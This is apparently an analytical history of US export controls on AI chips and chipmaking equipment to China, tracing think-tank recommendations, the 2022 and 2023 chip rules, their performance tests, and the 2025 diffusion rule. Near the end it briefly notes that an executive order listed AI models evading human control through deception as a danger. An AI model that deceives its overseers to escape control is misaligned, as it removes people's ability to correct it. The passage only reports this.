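The argument also depended on China being unable to build such machines itself. Khan and Flynn thought China had little chance of developing a full equipment industry in the foreseeable future. It made about 2 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment, and its firms had hired experienced engineers mainly from Taiwan, which makes chips but few of the machines. By 2017, one large state fund had spent about $8.3 billion on factories but at most $1 billion on equipment and materials. However, the low spending may only mean that China had not tried very hard while it could still buy what it needed.

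The obvious objection was that equipment companies would lose sales, because by late 2018 China was the second-largest importer of American chipmaking equipment. Khan and Flynn replied that the world would want the same number of chips wherever they were made, so if Chinese factories closed, factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would expand and buy the machines instead. ASML's chief executive had said much the same about the lost EUV sale. Khan and Flynn accepted that equipment companies would lose revenue in the short term, and suggested that the allies share the cost of chip research to make up for it.

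### Withhold the machines, sell the chips

Matheny told the Commerce Department in January 2019 that AI chips were "not currently desirable points of export control". He wrote that most of the chips American companies exported would never threaten anyone's security or human rights, and that selling them preserved a position in the supply chain that the United States might want to use later. His main worry was import substitution. Chinese companies have little reason to buy worse chips at home while they can buy from Nvidia. If the United States blocks those sales, the same companies become customers of Chinese chip designers and factories, which gain money and experience.

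Matheny's example was the supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight. According to his letter, export controls stopped Intel from supplying its processors in 2016, China substituted its own, and the machine became the fastest in the world. Flynn repeated the story. Both got it slightly wrong, because the chips Intel could not sell were for a different machine, Tianhe-2, and the restrictions came in 2014 and 2015. TaihuLight took first place in June 2016, less than two years after the Commerce Department first told Intel that it needed a licence. That is a short time to design a processor and build a supercomputer around it, so China had probably started before the restrictions. The episode shows that a substitute was available, but it is weaker evidence that the American controls led China to develop it.

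Flynn's paper added that controls on AI chips would work only if controls on chipmaking equipment came first, since otherwise the target country would build more factories. Without stronger equipment controls, he wrote, broader restrictions on chips were "likely to be counter productive".

Khan and Flynn went further and made continued sales part of the plan. They wrote that the allies "should export chips to China for peaceful commercial purposes" but refuse to sell them to its armed forces and surveillance agencies. In a note to this passage, they warned that chip controls might be inadvisable until strict equipment controls had reduced China's factory capacity. They wanted to keep China dependent so that democracies could decide, customer by customer, what Chinese buyers could do with advanced chips, which is possible only while China is still buying them.

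*Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk et al. 2020), a report on cooperation with allies published in the same month as Flynn's paper, took a similar position. One of its five authors was Tarun Chhabra, later a central figure in the White House work on the controls. The third of its ten proposals was "Exploit hardware chokepoints". China spent more than $260 billion a year on imported chips, about one and a half times what it spent on imported oil. *Agile Alliances* recommended that the United States coordinate controls on lithography machines with the Netherlands and Japan, and controls on deposition, etching and inspection machines with Japan. It also proposed that, if those controls took effect, the United States, Taiwan and South Korea should agree on terms for selling AI chips to China. Those terms could have been strict, but the stated goal was to maintain "China's dependence on imports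 of AI chips", which makes little sense if the imports stop.

Khan's 2021 supply-chain reports made the same argument. A CSET summary identified the stages of production where the allies had the most leverage, and the accompanying policy brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, recommended limiting China's access to important inputs so that China would keep importing its advanced chips.

NSCAI also concentrated on equipment. Its interim report of November 2019 recommended controls to protect American and allied advantages in AI hardware, "in particular in semiconductor manufacturing equipment", as the law firm MassPoint noted at the time. The final report, in March 2021, called on the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to deny China advanced lithography machines, including immersion machines. It also recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China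 in chipmaking, which made officials' old informal practice an explicit goal.

The 2022 rule banned sales of advanced chips to every buyer in China, including the commercial sales Khan and Flynn had wanted to protect. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, complained in *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023) that the ban applied "even for benign commercial uses".

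This is the best published evidence for distinguishing between the causal explanations. If officials had only carried out the researchers' recommendations, they would have restricted equipment across China and continued to license chips for civilian buyers. The rule's equipment controls match that advice, but they also match the campaign against ASML's sale, which began before CSET existed. Its chip controls more closely resemble the government's earlier actions against Chinese supercomputer laboratories and Huawei. The strong claim that BIS turned CSET's papers into law therefore fails a hoop test.

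A weaker version is still possible, because "not currently" and "not yet" left open a later chip ban. Someone who accepted Flynn's reasoning in 2020 could support a ban once the equipment controls were in place. CNAS (2025) does date the first equipment controls on China to 2019 and the first AI chip controls to 2022. But the early equipment controls covered only particular machines and companies, well short of the strict controls that Khan and Flynn had made a condition. BIS imposed the country-wide equipment controls at the same time as the chip ban.

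The law had changed too. Matheny, Flynn and Chhabra's group all wrote before May 2020, when the Huawei rule first showed that Washington could stop TSMC from delivering a chip to a Chinese customer. Before then, a ban on AI chips would have been hard to enforce on chips made in Taiwan. That may have influenced what they thought worth proposing, although the reason they gave was import substitution, which the Huawei rule did not address. If Khan, Chhabra and Buchanan changed their minds in office, they may still have influenced the chip ban a great deal, but their published recommendations would be poor evidence of how they did so.

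### The reasons the authors gave

In these three documents, Matheny, Flynn and Khan did not write about AI systems escaping human control or causing a catastrophe. Matheny's letter warned of "substantial risks to national and global security" if democracies lost their lead in AI. Writing alone, Flynn gave the same reason and also cited human rights. Khan and Flynn wrote about hypersonic and nuclear weapons, drones and surveillance, and listed AI as one of several technologies that depend on advanced chips.

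Imbrie and colleagues presented their proposals as a defence of liberal democracy against "digital authoritarianism". They came nearest to a safety argument when they warned that rival armed forces might rush AI into use without enough testing, or build it into early-warning systems and so destabilise nuclear deterrence. They proposed common testing standards to address these risks, but did not link the risks to their chip proposal. Khan loosely linked chips to safety in the 2021 brief, arguing that if democracies controlled the production of advanced chips, they could make sure that AI and other technologies developed "safely and ethically". Hwang, who wasn't writing for CSET, was concerned about surveillance, unemployment and conflict between states.

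Some of these people also had ties to research on existential risk. Matheny was an alumnus of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Flynn thanked Jade Leung, a researcher there, for comments on his paper. In March 2021 Khan and seven co-authors published *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), the institute's review of the tools the US government could use to influence AI, and they thanked Matheny, Flynn and Toner. So AI risk researchers and CSET's chip specialists were reading and commenting on one another's work.

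They also had good reason to leave out catastrophe. The Export Control Reform Act required officials to identify technologies essential to national security, so a letter about human extinction would have been of little use to BIS. Even researchers from the Oxford institute wrote in terms of national security when they addressed a defence audience. *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, 2019), published on the national-security site War on the Rocks, opened with the problem of keeping America's technological advantage as China rises.

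Groups that were open about catastrophic risk did approach the same policymakers. In September 2020, while NSCAI was preparing its final report, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence answered its request for public comment with a joint submission, *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020).

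Fear of catastrophe may have led some of the CSET authors to study chips, and they may then have tailored their arguments to their readers. They may also have meant exactly what they wrote. The papers would have been nearly the same either way. An official who found them convincing would have been convinced by an argument about weapons, surveillance and China, whatever the authors' motives. Evidence that the idea of AI risk had influence therefore has to come from outside these texts, such as from who chose the topic and who paid for the work.

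### Similar advice without the AI argument

Other writers argued for similar controls in 2020 without basing their case on AI. Roslyn Layton, in *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security*, argued that the spirit of the Wassenaar Arrangement and of the 2018 export law required the United States to keep certain chipmaking equipment from strengthening foreign armed forces. She sorted the debate into those who wanted no restrictions, those who wanted to separate the American and Chinese technology industries, and those who wanted to balance trade and security.

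The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, based its argument on the competitiveness of American industry. ITIF (2020) opposed unilateral US export controls and favored joint controls with like-minded chipmaking countries. It wanted each control lifted once the technology was available from countries outside the group. Obama's science advisers had also called for joint controls in 2017. Flynn and Khan held much the same view about allies, because a machine was not a chokepoint if China could buy it from Japan.

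An official in 2021 could therefore have found the case for joint equipment controls in several places. CSET supplied more detail than most, including which machines mattered and which governments would have to cooperate. It also explained why AI made chips important, and that explanation fits the later chip ban better than CSET's recommendations do. A military case for equipment controls concerns what Chinese factories can make. If computing power is what limits AI, what Chinese companies can buy matters just as much, because a Chinese laboratory with ten thousand imported A100s already has the computing power.

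Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and others published the fullest statement of the argument, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, in February 2024. They argued that governments can detect AI computing power, deny it to particular users and measure it, and that its supply chain is extremely concentrated. People now often cite the paper as the foundation of the field, but it appeared sixteen months after the chip controls and more than three months after Biden's order on AI, so it could not have influenced either.

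## How the October 2022 chip controls were made

In 2019 and 2020, Matheny, Chhabra and Khan argued in print for keeping China dependent on imported AI chips. In 2021 they were working on technology policy for President Biden, and in October 2022 his administration banned the sale of the best of these chips to China. By most accounts, a small White House team that included them drove the ban.

Officials kept the plan secret while they worked on it so that China would not learn how much they meant to restrict. Two months after the rule came out, Slesinger, a former government employee with no inside knowledge, was still guessing who had made it. He wrote in *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine* that a small team in the White House was probably responsible.

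The details come from interviews that officials gave years later. For its 2025 article, The Wire China spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials from the Biden and both Trump administrations, many of whom remained anonymous. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), a Washington think tank, interviewed 33 former Biden officials for a history of their China policy, and warned readers about the officials' "perhaps self-aggrandizements". McGuire is a named source for The Wire China, and Carnegie thanks him, Chhabra and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, for their help. The two accounts may therefore agree in places because they relied on the same people.

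Most of these people have reputations tied to the controls. Chhabra also has a professional interest, because he now runs national security policy at Anthropic, an AI developer that campaigns for strict chip controls. But Carnegie also heard from Treasury officials, who had been sceptical of broad controls, so its account of the internal debate doesn't rely only on the side that won.

### A small team and an early instruction

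Sullivan expected technology to define national security. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, he recalled creating "from whole cloth" a technology directorate on the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff. Chhabra ran the directorate. Matheny, who was more senior, worked for both the NSC and the White House science office and oversaw domestic and international technology policy. He left to lead RAND in 2022, before the rule came out. McGuire joined the NSC technology team.

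McGuire and Chhabra worked with the NSC's international economists to identify the chokepoints in the chip supply chain and the laws that would let the United States use them, according to Carnegie. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra also got the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to cooperate. Khan helped design the controls. Buchanan also joined the administration, but The Wire China does not describe what he contributed to the rule.

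The evidence is therefore strongest for Chhabra and McGuire, neither of whom had a public record of work on existential risk. Matheny did have one, but Carnegie describes his role as general oversight and does not credit him with any particular part of the controls.

During the transition, before any of its members had taken up their posts, the team was told to work first on chipmaking equipment. The Wire China does not identify who gave the instruction. The instruction did not mention AI chips, so the team had more room to influence whether the government would restrict those too.

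By the summer of 2021 the technology directorate had set out its approach in a strategy paper, and the NSC's Principals Committee, made up of the heads of the main departments, had approved it. An initial plan for the controls was ready by late 2021. Sullivan backed the work throughout. He told ChinaTalk that his staff "had no trouble banging on my door" when wars and other crises distracted him from long-term projects such as the chip controls.

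Biden's instructions were mixed, so supporters of a broad rule and supporters of a narrow one could both say they were doing what he wanted. Former officials told The Wire China that he wanted narrow controls and used phrases such as "use a scalpel". But on economic and technological competition with China in general, four people remember him telling his team to "go for the jugular". Sullivan's slogan for the policy was "small yard, high fence", which meant restricting only a few technologies, but tightly. A former senior official complained to Carnegie that the phrase meant "too many things to too many people".

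Accounts differ on when Biden approved the controls. The Wire China reports that he had done so by early 2022, while Carnegie describes a debate that delayed the final decision for most of that year. He may have approved the controls in principle early and left their scope undecided.

### Why the plan grew to include chips

The Wire China calls the ban on AI chips "a critical extension" of the equipment plan. According to Carnegie, Chhabra's directorate believed that AI systems improve very quickly as developers use more computing power to train them. On that view, a small restriction at "the start of the scaling curve" would make a large difference later, so the United States had to act early. Equipment controls alone could not achieve this while Chinese companies could still order A100s from Nvidia. The directorate also drew on informal contacts at the leading AI companies to assess the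 risks.

The belief in the importance of computing power also changed the government's old aim of keeping China two generations behind in chipmaking. A developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. If each generation is twice as fast as the last, four chips from two generations back can do roughly the work of one new chip, for a buyer who can afford the extra electricity. Carnegie reports that officials expected China to find a way around the energy and cost limits. In a September 2022 speech, Sullivan said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

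If AI research influenced the rule, it most likely did so through officials' belief in scaling. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the month after the controls came out, so officials who already believed in scaling had probably learned about it from specialists. However, they described their reasoning to Carnegie only after ChatGPT had made that belief look farsighted, so they may remember believing in scaling more firmly than they did at the time.

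### The argument with Treasury and Commerce

Everyone in the administration agreed that some controls were necessary, but they disagreed about how far to go. Carnegie puts the NSC and the departments of Defense, State and Energy on one side, and the Treasury, Commerce and the US Trade Representative on the other. The Treasury objected most strongly. Its secretary, Janet Yellen, and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, preferred that China keep depending on American technology. Treasury officials expected China to catch up whatever the United States did. They argued that the United States would have more leverage in future negotiations if Chinese AI ran on American chips, and that a ban would push China to build its own chip industry.

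The Treasury was now making CSET's old argument for selling chips, and the team opposing it was led by people from CSET. This reversal counts against the view that these officials went into government to carry out their published recommendations.

One reason for the controls was that Biden's team no longer thought China could be kept dependent on American technology. They argued that Xi Jinping was already trying to replace it, so continued sales would only help the Chinese military develop AI faster in the meantime. Chhabra still held this view in 2025, when he told ChinaTalk that China usually buys a technology until it can make it and then pushes the foreign supplier out, and that there was "next to no likelihood" of stopping this in AI. He thought the important question was how far ahead the United States could get before China succeeded.

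The plan also included the equipment controls that Flynn had made a condition for restricting chips. Their importance became clear by accident in September 2022, when the public knew only that Nvidia could no longer sell its best chips to China. Critics pointed out that Chinese chip designers, who had struggled to find customers, would now gain Nvidia's customers. CSIS agreed, but thought the October rule solved this problem because no factory abroad could make the Chinese designers' most advanced chips, and factories in China could not buy the machines needed to make them.

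That answer works only if China can't build the machines itself. Carnegie credits research by CSET and NSCAI with showing that building them would be very hard. The equipment research therefore seems to have strengthened the case for the chip ban, even though it was written partly to support continued chip sales.

Accounts of the Commerce Department's position are harder to reconcile. Carnegie reports that Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, shared the Treasury's more liberal view. But three weeks after the rule came out, Estevez, who worked for her, said in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022) that "we do not balance trade with national security". He added that Raimondo had told him to protect national security, and that he did not consult his counterpart on trade before acting. He was speaking in public about a rule he had just issued, so he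 had reason to present a united front. Raimondo said in December 2024 that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand". Estevez later told The Wire China that she meant only that controls stop being useful once China can make something as good.

The companies' role is disputed too. An NSC official told Carnegie that Nvidia and others waged a "scorched-earth campaign", and Carnegie concludes that lobbying helped delay the decision. But The Wire China reports that the 2022 controls caught Nvidia off guard. Nvidia is unlikely to have campaigned hard against controls it didn't expect, so much of the campaign the official described probably happened after October 2022. Carnegie also describes chip equipment manufacturers as fairly supportive, while The Wire China reports that the three largest American ones hired lobbyists and sent many letters to Congress and federal agencies.

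Biden sided with the NSC. According to Carnegie, he thought it common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. But the opponents got a more cautious start than the NSC wanted, and officials planned to update the limits every year.

### Going ahead without Japan and the Netherlands

The administration spent months trying to persuade Japan and the Netherlands to adopt their own equipment controls. Both were reluctant, and the administration went ahead alone.

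At the CNAS event, Estevez gave two reasons why this was less risky than it looked. First, only American companies made the roughly 11 kinds of tool the new rule added to the control list. ASML and Tokyo Electron might learn to make them, but he expected an agreement before then. Second, the allies kept telling American officials that the United States should have "skin in the game", and he described the rule as a down payment. He also said some allied governments preferred the United States to be "the bad guy" because it gave them an excuse.

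By then the administration had already used its main legal tool, the foreign direct product rule, against Russia in February 2022. According to The Wire China, officials were planning to apply the rule to China when Russia massed troops near Ukraine in late 2021. At a Christmas party, Sullivan asked why the government would not do the same to Russia. The Russia controls exempted countries that adopted similar ones, and Estevez offered the allies the same exemption for chips.

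In January 2023 Sullivan invited his Japanese and Dutch counterparts to separate meetings in Washington, and by the end of the month both countries had agreed to adopt their own controls. Chhabra believes that allies take the United States more seriously once it has acted. According to Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, Japan agreed reluctantly. He told The Wire China that Japan could accept losing business in China but not a conflict with the United States. Both countries' later controls were weaker than Washington wanted.

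Officials also disagree about why the rule came out when it did. On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with large military exercises. On 26 August the administration privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China. One official told Carnegie that China's reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". A former official told The Wire China that the exercises made the work more urgent, but that the controls were not a direct response to them. Estevez said in October 2022 that the timing "just worked out", because the rule was ready.

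The dates support the more modest versions. The team had a plan by late 2021, and nobody could have written one of the most complex rules in BIS's history in the nine weeks between Pelosi's visit and 7 October. The crisis may have brought the announcement forward by weeks or months, and may have made it easier for hesitant officials to agree, but only because the team already had a plan.

### What the rule restricted

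The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) contains several overlapping controls. The best known requires a licence, which the Bureau normally refuses, to send advanced AI chips or computers containing them to anyone in China. According to CSIS, even an American company could not buy them for a data centre in China. The foreign direct product rule extends this control to chips made abroad, including those designed by Chinese companies, so TSMC could no longer make an advanced AI chip for a Chinese designer and ship it to China. A Chinese company that uses American software to design such a chip also needs a US licence to send the design out of China.

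BIS also required licences for many goods bound for any supercomputer in China. The rules made it much harder for 28 organisations already on the Entity List, including the defence university and supercomputing centres listed in 2015, to get chips made abroad.

The equipment controls covered factories that made advanced chips. For logic chips, which do calculations, this meant 16 or 14 nanometres or smaller, and two kinds of memory chip had separate limits. BIS would normally refuse applications for Chinese-owned factories that made such chips, but would judge those for allied companies' factories in China case by case. It also restricted the sale of American parts to Chinese companies that wanted to build their own chipmaking machines. American citizens and residents now needed a licence to help an advanced Chinese factory, for example by adjusting its machines.

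SMIC had started mass production at 14 nanometres only that year, and CSIS concluded that the United States was trying to shut down SMIC's 14-nanometre line. But Estevez stressed that Chinese factories could still make chips of 28 nanometres and above for products such as washing machines. Khan and Flynn had wanted to limit China to 65-nanometre lithography machines. The administration's controls were therefore stricter than they had recommended on chips but looser on chipmaking.

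The equipment controls took effect on the day BIS announced them, the limits on American workers five days later, and the chip controls on 21 October. BIS said the equipment controls were too urgent to go through the 2018 export law's process for emerging technologies, which would have required it to ask for public comments first.

### The test for a chip

A chip fell under the 2022 ban only if it met two conditions. The first was a speed score of 4,800 or more. BIS calculated this score by multiplying the number of operations the chip performs each second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation, which is the number of binary digits in the numbers it works with. BIS later named the score total processing performance (TPP).

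Longer numbers are more precise but take more computation to process. AI developers often train models with 16-bit numbers, because the small loss of precision does little harm and the chip runs much faster. An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit. It can perform twice as many 8-bit operations, 624 trillion, which gives the same TPP (624 × 8 = 4,992). Multiplying by bit length lets BIS compare chips that do different kinds of arithmetic.

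The second condition concerns the speed of the chip's connections to other chips. According to Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), a chip meets it if its total transfer rate is 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions and excluding connections to ordinary working memory. Developers need fast connections because thousands of chips training one model must constantly exchange results. The condition was meant to leave powerful games console chips on the market, since they work mostly alone and do not need such connections.

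The A100 transfers exactly 600 gigabytes a second. BIS had evidently set both limits so as to catch it.

But the ban covered only chips that met both conditions, so a company could avoid it by changing either one. Nvidia kept the A100's speed, cut its connections to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold this version in China as the A800. It made a similar version of the H100, called the H800. A Chinese developer with enough A800s had the same raw computing power as before, and lost only some time while the chips exchanged data.

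### Missiles, surveillance and general AI

Some of Biden's officials told Carnegie that restrictions were essential to winning the race to artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Defence officials had the more immediate worry that China's armed forces were catching up.

In public, officials talked about weapons and repression. BIS's official text mentions nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and surveillance. At the CNAS event, Estevez listed sensors, radar, precision-guided weapons and AI that China was using against its own people. He was a career defence official and may well have thought about the chips mainly in those terms.

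Chhabra later explained to ChinaTalk how the public reasons for the controls differed from his own. He said the development of language models was "a big focus" in 2022, but "the easiest thing for people to understand" was that computers with these chips help to design weapons and model nuclear explosions. He said the chips did have these uses, but the work used too few of them for export controls to affect it much.

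Chhabra now works for a company that makes language models, and has reason to emphasise them. The chip test offers some independent support for his account, because BIS published it in 2022. Scientists who simulate nuclear explosions generally need precise 64-bit arithmetic. By Nvidia's figures, an A100 performs at most 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations a second, which would give it a score of only 19.5 × 64 = 1,248. It reached 4,800 because of the less precise arithmetic that suits AI. Officials who cared mainly about nuclear simulation would have had little reason to write the test this way, especially since the separate supercomputer controls already dealt with it. (The test fits other military uses of AI just as well as it fits language models.)

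Military concerns are a simpler explanation for the ban on civilian buyers than concern about general AI, which a private company might well be the first to build. CSIS points out that the 2015 ban on selling Intel chips to China's defence university had failed, as shell companies kept buying the chips and the university kept building supercomputers with them. China also has a policy of "military-civil fusion", which gives its armed forces access to the best commercial technology. An official who cared only about missiles could therefore conclude that the United States had to stop selling to civilian buyers too.

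None of the officials quoted in these accounts said they wanted chip controls because AI might escape human control. Those who talked about general AI believed, like AI risk researchers, that more computing power could soon produce very powerful systems, but they used this belief to argue that the United States should have general AI first. So if the researchers influenced these officials' reasons, they did so much more through their forecasts about AI than through their fear of catastrophe.

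### The 2023 repair

The A800 and H800 led to a new argument that lasted for months. Commerce proposed keeping a chip like the A800 on sale, but lost. Raimondo did support other parts of the new rule, including extending it to the foreign offices and data centres of companies headquartered in China.

On 17 October 2023, BIS dropped the condition about connections, so data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence however slowly they exchanged data. These included the A800 and H800.

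A company could still get around the limit by dividing a large chip into several small ones, each scoring under 4,800, and selling them together. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. If Nvidia cut it into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 1,664 but the same density, because its area would also be a third as large.

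The new rule covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, which would include all three. Export Compliance Daily also lists a lower band of controlled chips, which have either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. BIS explained that some chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

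| Nvidia chip | TPP | Connection speed (gigabytes a second) | Performance density | Under the 2022 test | Under the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | restricted | restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | allowed | restricted |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | restricted | restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | allowed | allowed |

The H20 was Nvidia's response to the 2023 rule. Its TPP was just under 2,400 and its density just under 3.2, so Nvidia could sell it in China until the Trump administration restricted it in 2025. Thea Kendler, who helped run BIS under Biden, told The Wire China that drawing the line was "a fraught process", and that officials had to keep updating it as their information changed.

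Both tests measure one chip at a time and do not limit how many a customer can buy. In 2025, Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell China a weakened version of its next flagship chip, the B300. Khan said Chinese companies could make up for the weaker chips by buying more of them, so unlimited sales would amount to cancelling the policy.

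## The reasons the government gave for each chip rule

Chhabra and other officials explained their reasons to interviewers after they knew how important language models had become, but BIS gave its reasons at the time, in the preamble to each rule. The preamble, published in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, explains the rule's purpose but does not change the law. Between 2022 and 2025, BIS's explanations shifted from China's weapons and surveillance towards the AI models that chips can train.

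In the table, a foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and a dual-use model has both civilian and military uses. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a closed-weight model is one whose developer keeps them secret.

| Rule | Stated harm | AI capability named | Accidents or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: chips and chipmaking equipment | China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction, human rights abuses | AI for military decisions, autonomous military systems and surveillance | none in the background section |
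| October 2023: chips | the same, with cyberattacks added | "frontier" models and large dual-use foundation models | none in the passages giving reasons |
| December 2024: equipment and high-bandwidth memory | the same, with weapons of mass destruction built by non-experts added | advanced AI models | none in the background section |
| January 2025: AI Diffusion Rule | threats to national security and foreign policy | advanced closed-weight dual-use models | none in the official summary |

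### October 2022: what an army can do with fast computers

In the first preamble, AI was one of several uses of advanced computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computers to make faster and more accurate military decisions, run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and improve the calculations behind nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It added that China used AI surveillance tools to track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". It also cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and its progress on exascale supercomputers.

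BIS wrote that it wanted to limit China's ability to develop AI further, but only "for uses that are contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". The rule still covered everyone in China, including civilian buyers. BIS explained that military-civil fusion made it hard for a seller to know where a product would end up.

Weapons of mass destruction were prominent in the preamble partly for a legal reason. The rule limited what Americans could do for advanced Chinese chip factories, even when no American goods were involved. The 2018 Export Control Reform Act requires the government to control what Americans do abroad, but only for a specific list of activities, including work on nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. BIS therefore had to connect chip-factory work, such as adjusting a machine, to something on that list. It argued that smaller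 transistors make faster chips, and that faster chips are critical for modelling nuclear explosions and simulating missiles. It also quoted an American intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

The restricted work was only loosely connected to such weapons. Replying to public comments a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged that some of the work might not involve them, but saw "a significant possibility" that it could. Chhabra did not expect export controls to affect nuclear modelling much, so a reader who relied on the preamble for his reasons would have overestimated the importance of nuclear weapons.

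### October 2023: models that chips can train

By the next autumn, BIS was writing about the models themselves. It used the word "frontier" for the most advanced AI and called large dual-use foundation models "particularly problematic" because they could help people design and use weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons. It also listed possible military uses of such models, including running unmanned combat systems, recognising targets, guiding hypersonic weapons and carrying out cyberattacks.

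BIS now judged chips largely by whether they could train these models. It tightened the limits because it had learned that some chips still on sale offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It reasoned that a buyer with enough money could still train a large model on the lower band of controlled chips. Sellers could ship these chips to China only after notifying BIS, which then had 25 days to review the sale with other departments.

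Officials described the same rules differently to different audiences. BIS's press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), mentioned Chinese military modernisation in its headline section. Raimondo told reporters that the controls covered technologies with "clear national security or human rights implications", according to Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023). Lawyers advising exporters, who looked at the technical content, concluded in Akin's *Department of Commerce Issues New Export Controls on Semiconductors* (2023) that the controls were aimed "in large part" at stopping China from developing frontier models.

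Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS, went further at a briefing that November. According to the edited transcript in WTTL's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*, she said that experts from civil society, industry and government had been working out which technologies to restrict. The aims were to keep an advantage over China and to prevent it from reaching what she called the "dangerous absolute capabilities" that later models might have.

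The two aims differ because an advantage depends on how far ahead the United States is, while an absolute capability, such as being able to guide someone through making a biological weapon, is dangerous even if the Americans have a better model. AI risk researchers often focus on absolute capabilities, and Kendler credited outside experts in the same sentence. But her example of a dangerous capability was weapons modelling, and she insisted that "our policy intent has not changed at all". "Civil society" could also mean many organisations other than those concerned with AI risk.

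Kendler also acknowledged that buyers could get around the chip test by connecting many weaker chips, and he asked companies for technical ways to put "hard limits on the number of chips in a network". Such a limit would restrict the total computing power available for training, which AI governance researchers wanted to regulate.

### December 2024: weapons made by non-experts

BIS next restricted high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI processor and supplies it with data fast enough to keep it busy. BIS gave four reasons in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The AI models and supercomputers that need this memory could help armies and intelligence agencies, make it easier for "non-experts" to develop weapons of mass destruction, support "powerful offensive cyber operations", and assist mass surveillance.

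The point about non-experts is odd in a rule about China, whose government has had nuclear weapons since 1964 and does not rely on non-experts to build them. It concerns a terrorist group or an individual who gets help from an AI model. BIS did not explain in the background section how keeping memory from China would prevent such help. One possible connection is that Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to download.

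The memory rule's wording probably came from Biden's 2023 order on AI. The order defined dual-use foundation models by three examples of the danger they might pose: making it easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling "powerful offensive cyber operations", and evading human control through deception. The memory rule lists the first two in the same sequence and in almost the same words, but has mass surveillance in place of the third.

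BIS took language from a document that mentioned loss of control, but it omitted that part. The omission does not prove that its officials thought the idea unimportant. The 2018 Act names human rights as a ground for export controls, so surveillance was an easier reason to defend legally. A model escaping its developer's control is also an awkward reason for restricting sales to China alone, since it could happen just as easily in the United States.

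In the same rule, BIS justified the equipment controls with older, military arguments. It described China's plan for an "independent and controllable" chip industry as part of an effort to build a world-class military by 2049, and cited Chinese state media calling chips the "main battlefield" of military-civil fusion. BIS therefore added the newer concerns about AI models to the military case without replacing it.

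### January 2025: country tiers and model weights

A week before Biden left office, BIS released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). Earlier rules had applied to China and to countries through which chips might reach it. BIS made exceptions to the new requirement that sorted countries into three tiers.

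The top tier had 18 close allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Companies based there could import chips without a licence once they had signed a certificate promising, among other things, not to rent the chips to outsiders for training the largest models without permission. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a buyer's certificate to be sent to BIS only if the chips' combined TPP reached 253 million, about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100s (253,000,000 ÷ 15,824).

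The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. BIS would keep refusing almost all of their applications.

Most of the world, including India, Poland and Switzerland, was in the middle tier. Each buyer there could import chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards a national limit of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027, unless the buyer was a data-centre operator that BIS had approved in advance.

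The small-order exception allowed buyers far too few chips to train the largest models. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Running nonstop at full speed, 1,700 of them would take almost two years to perform 10^26 operations, and considerably longer in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

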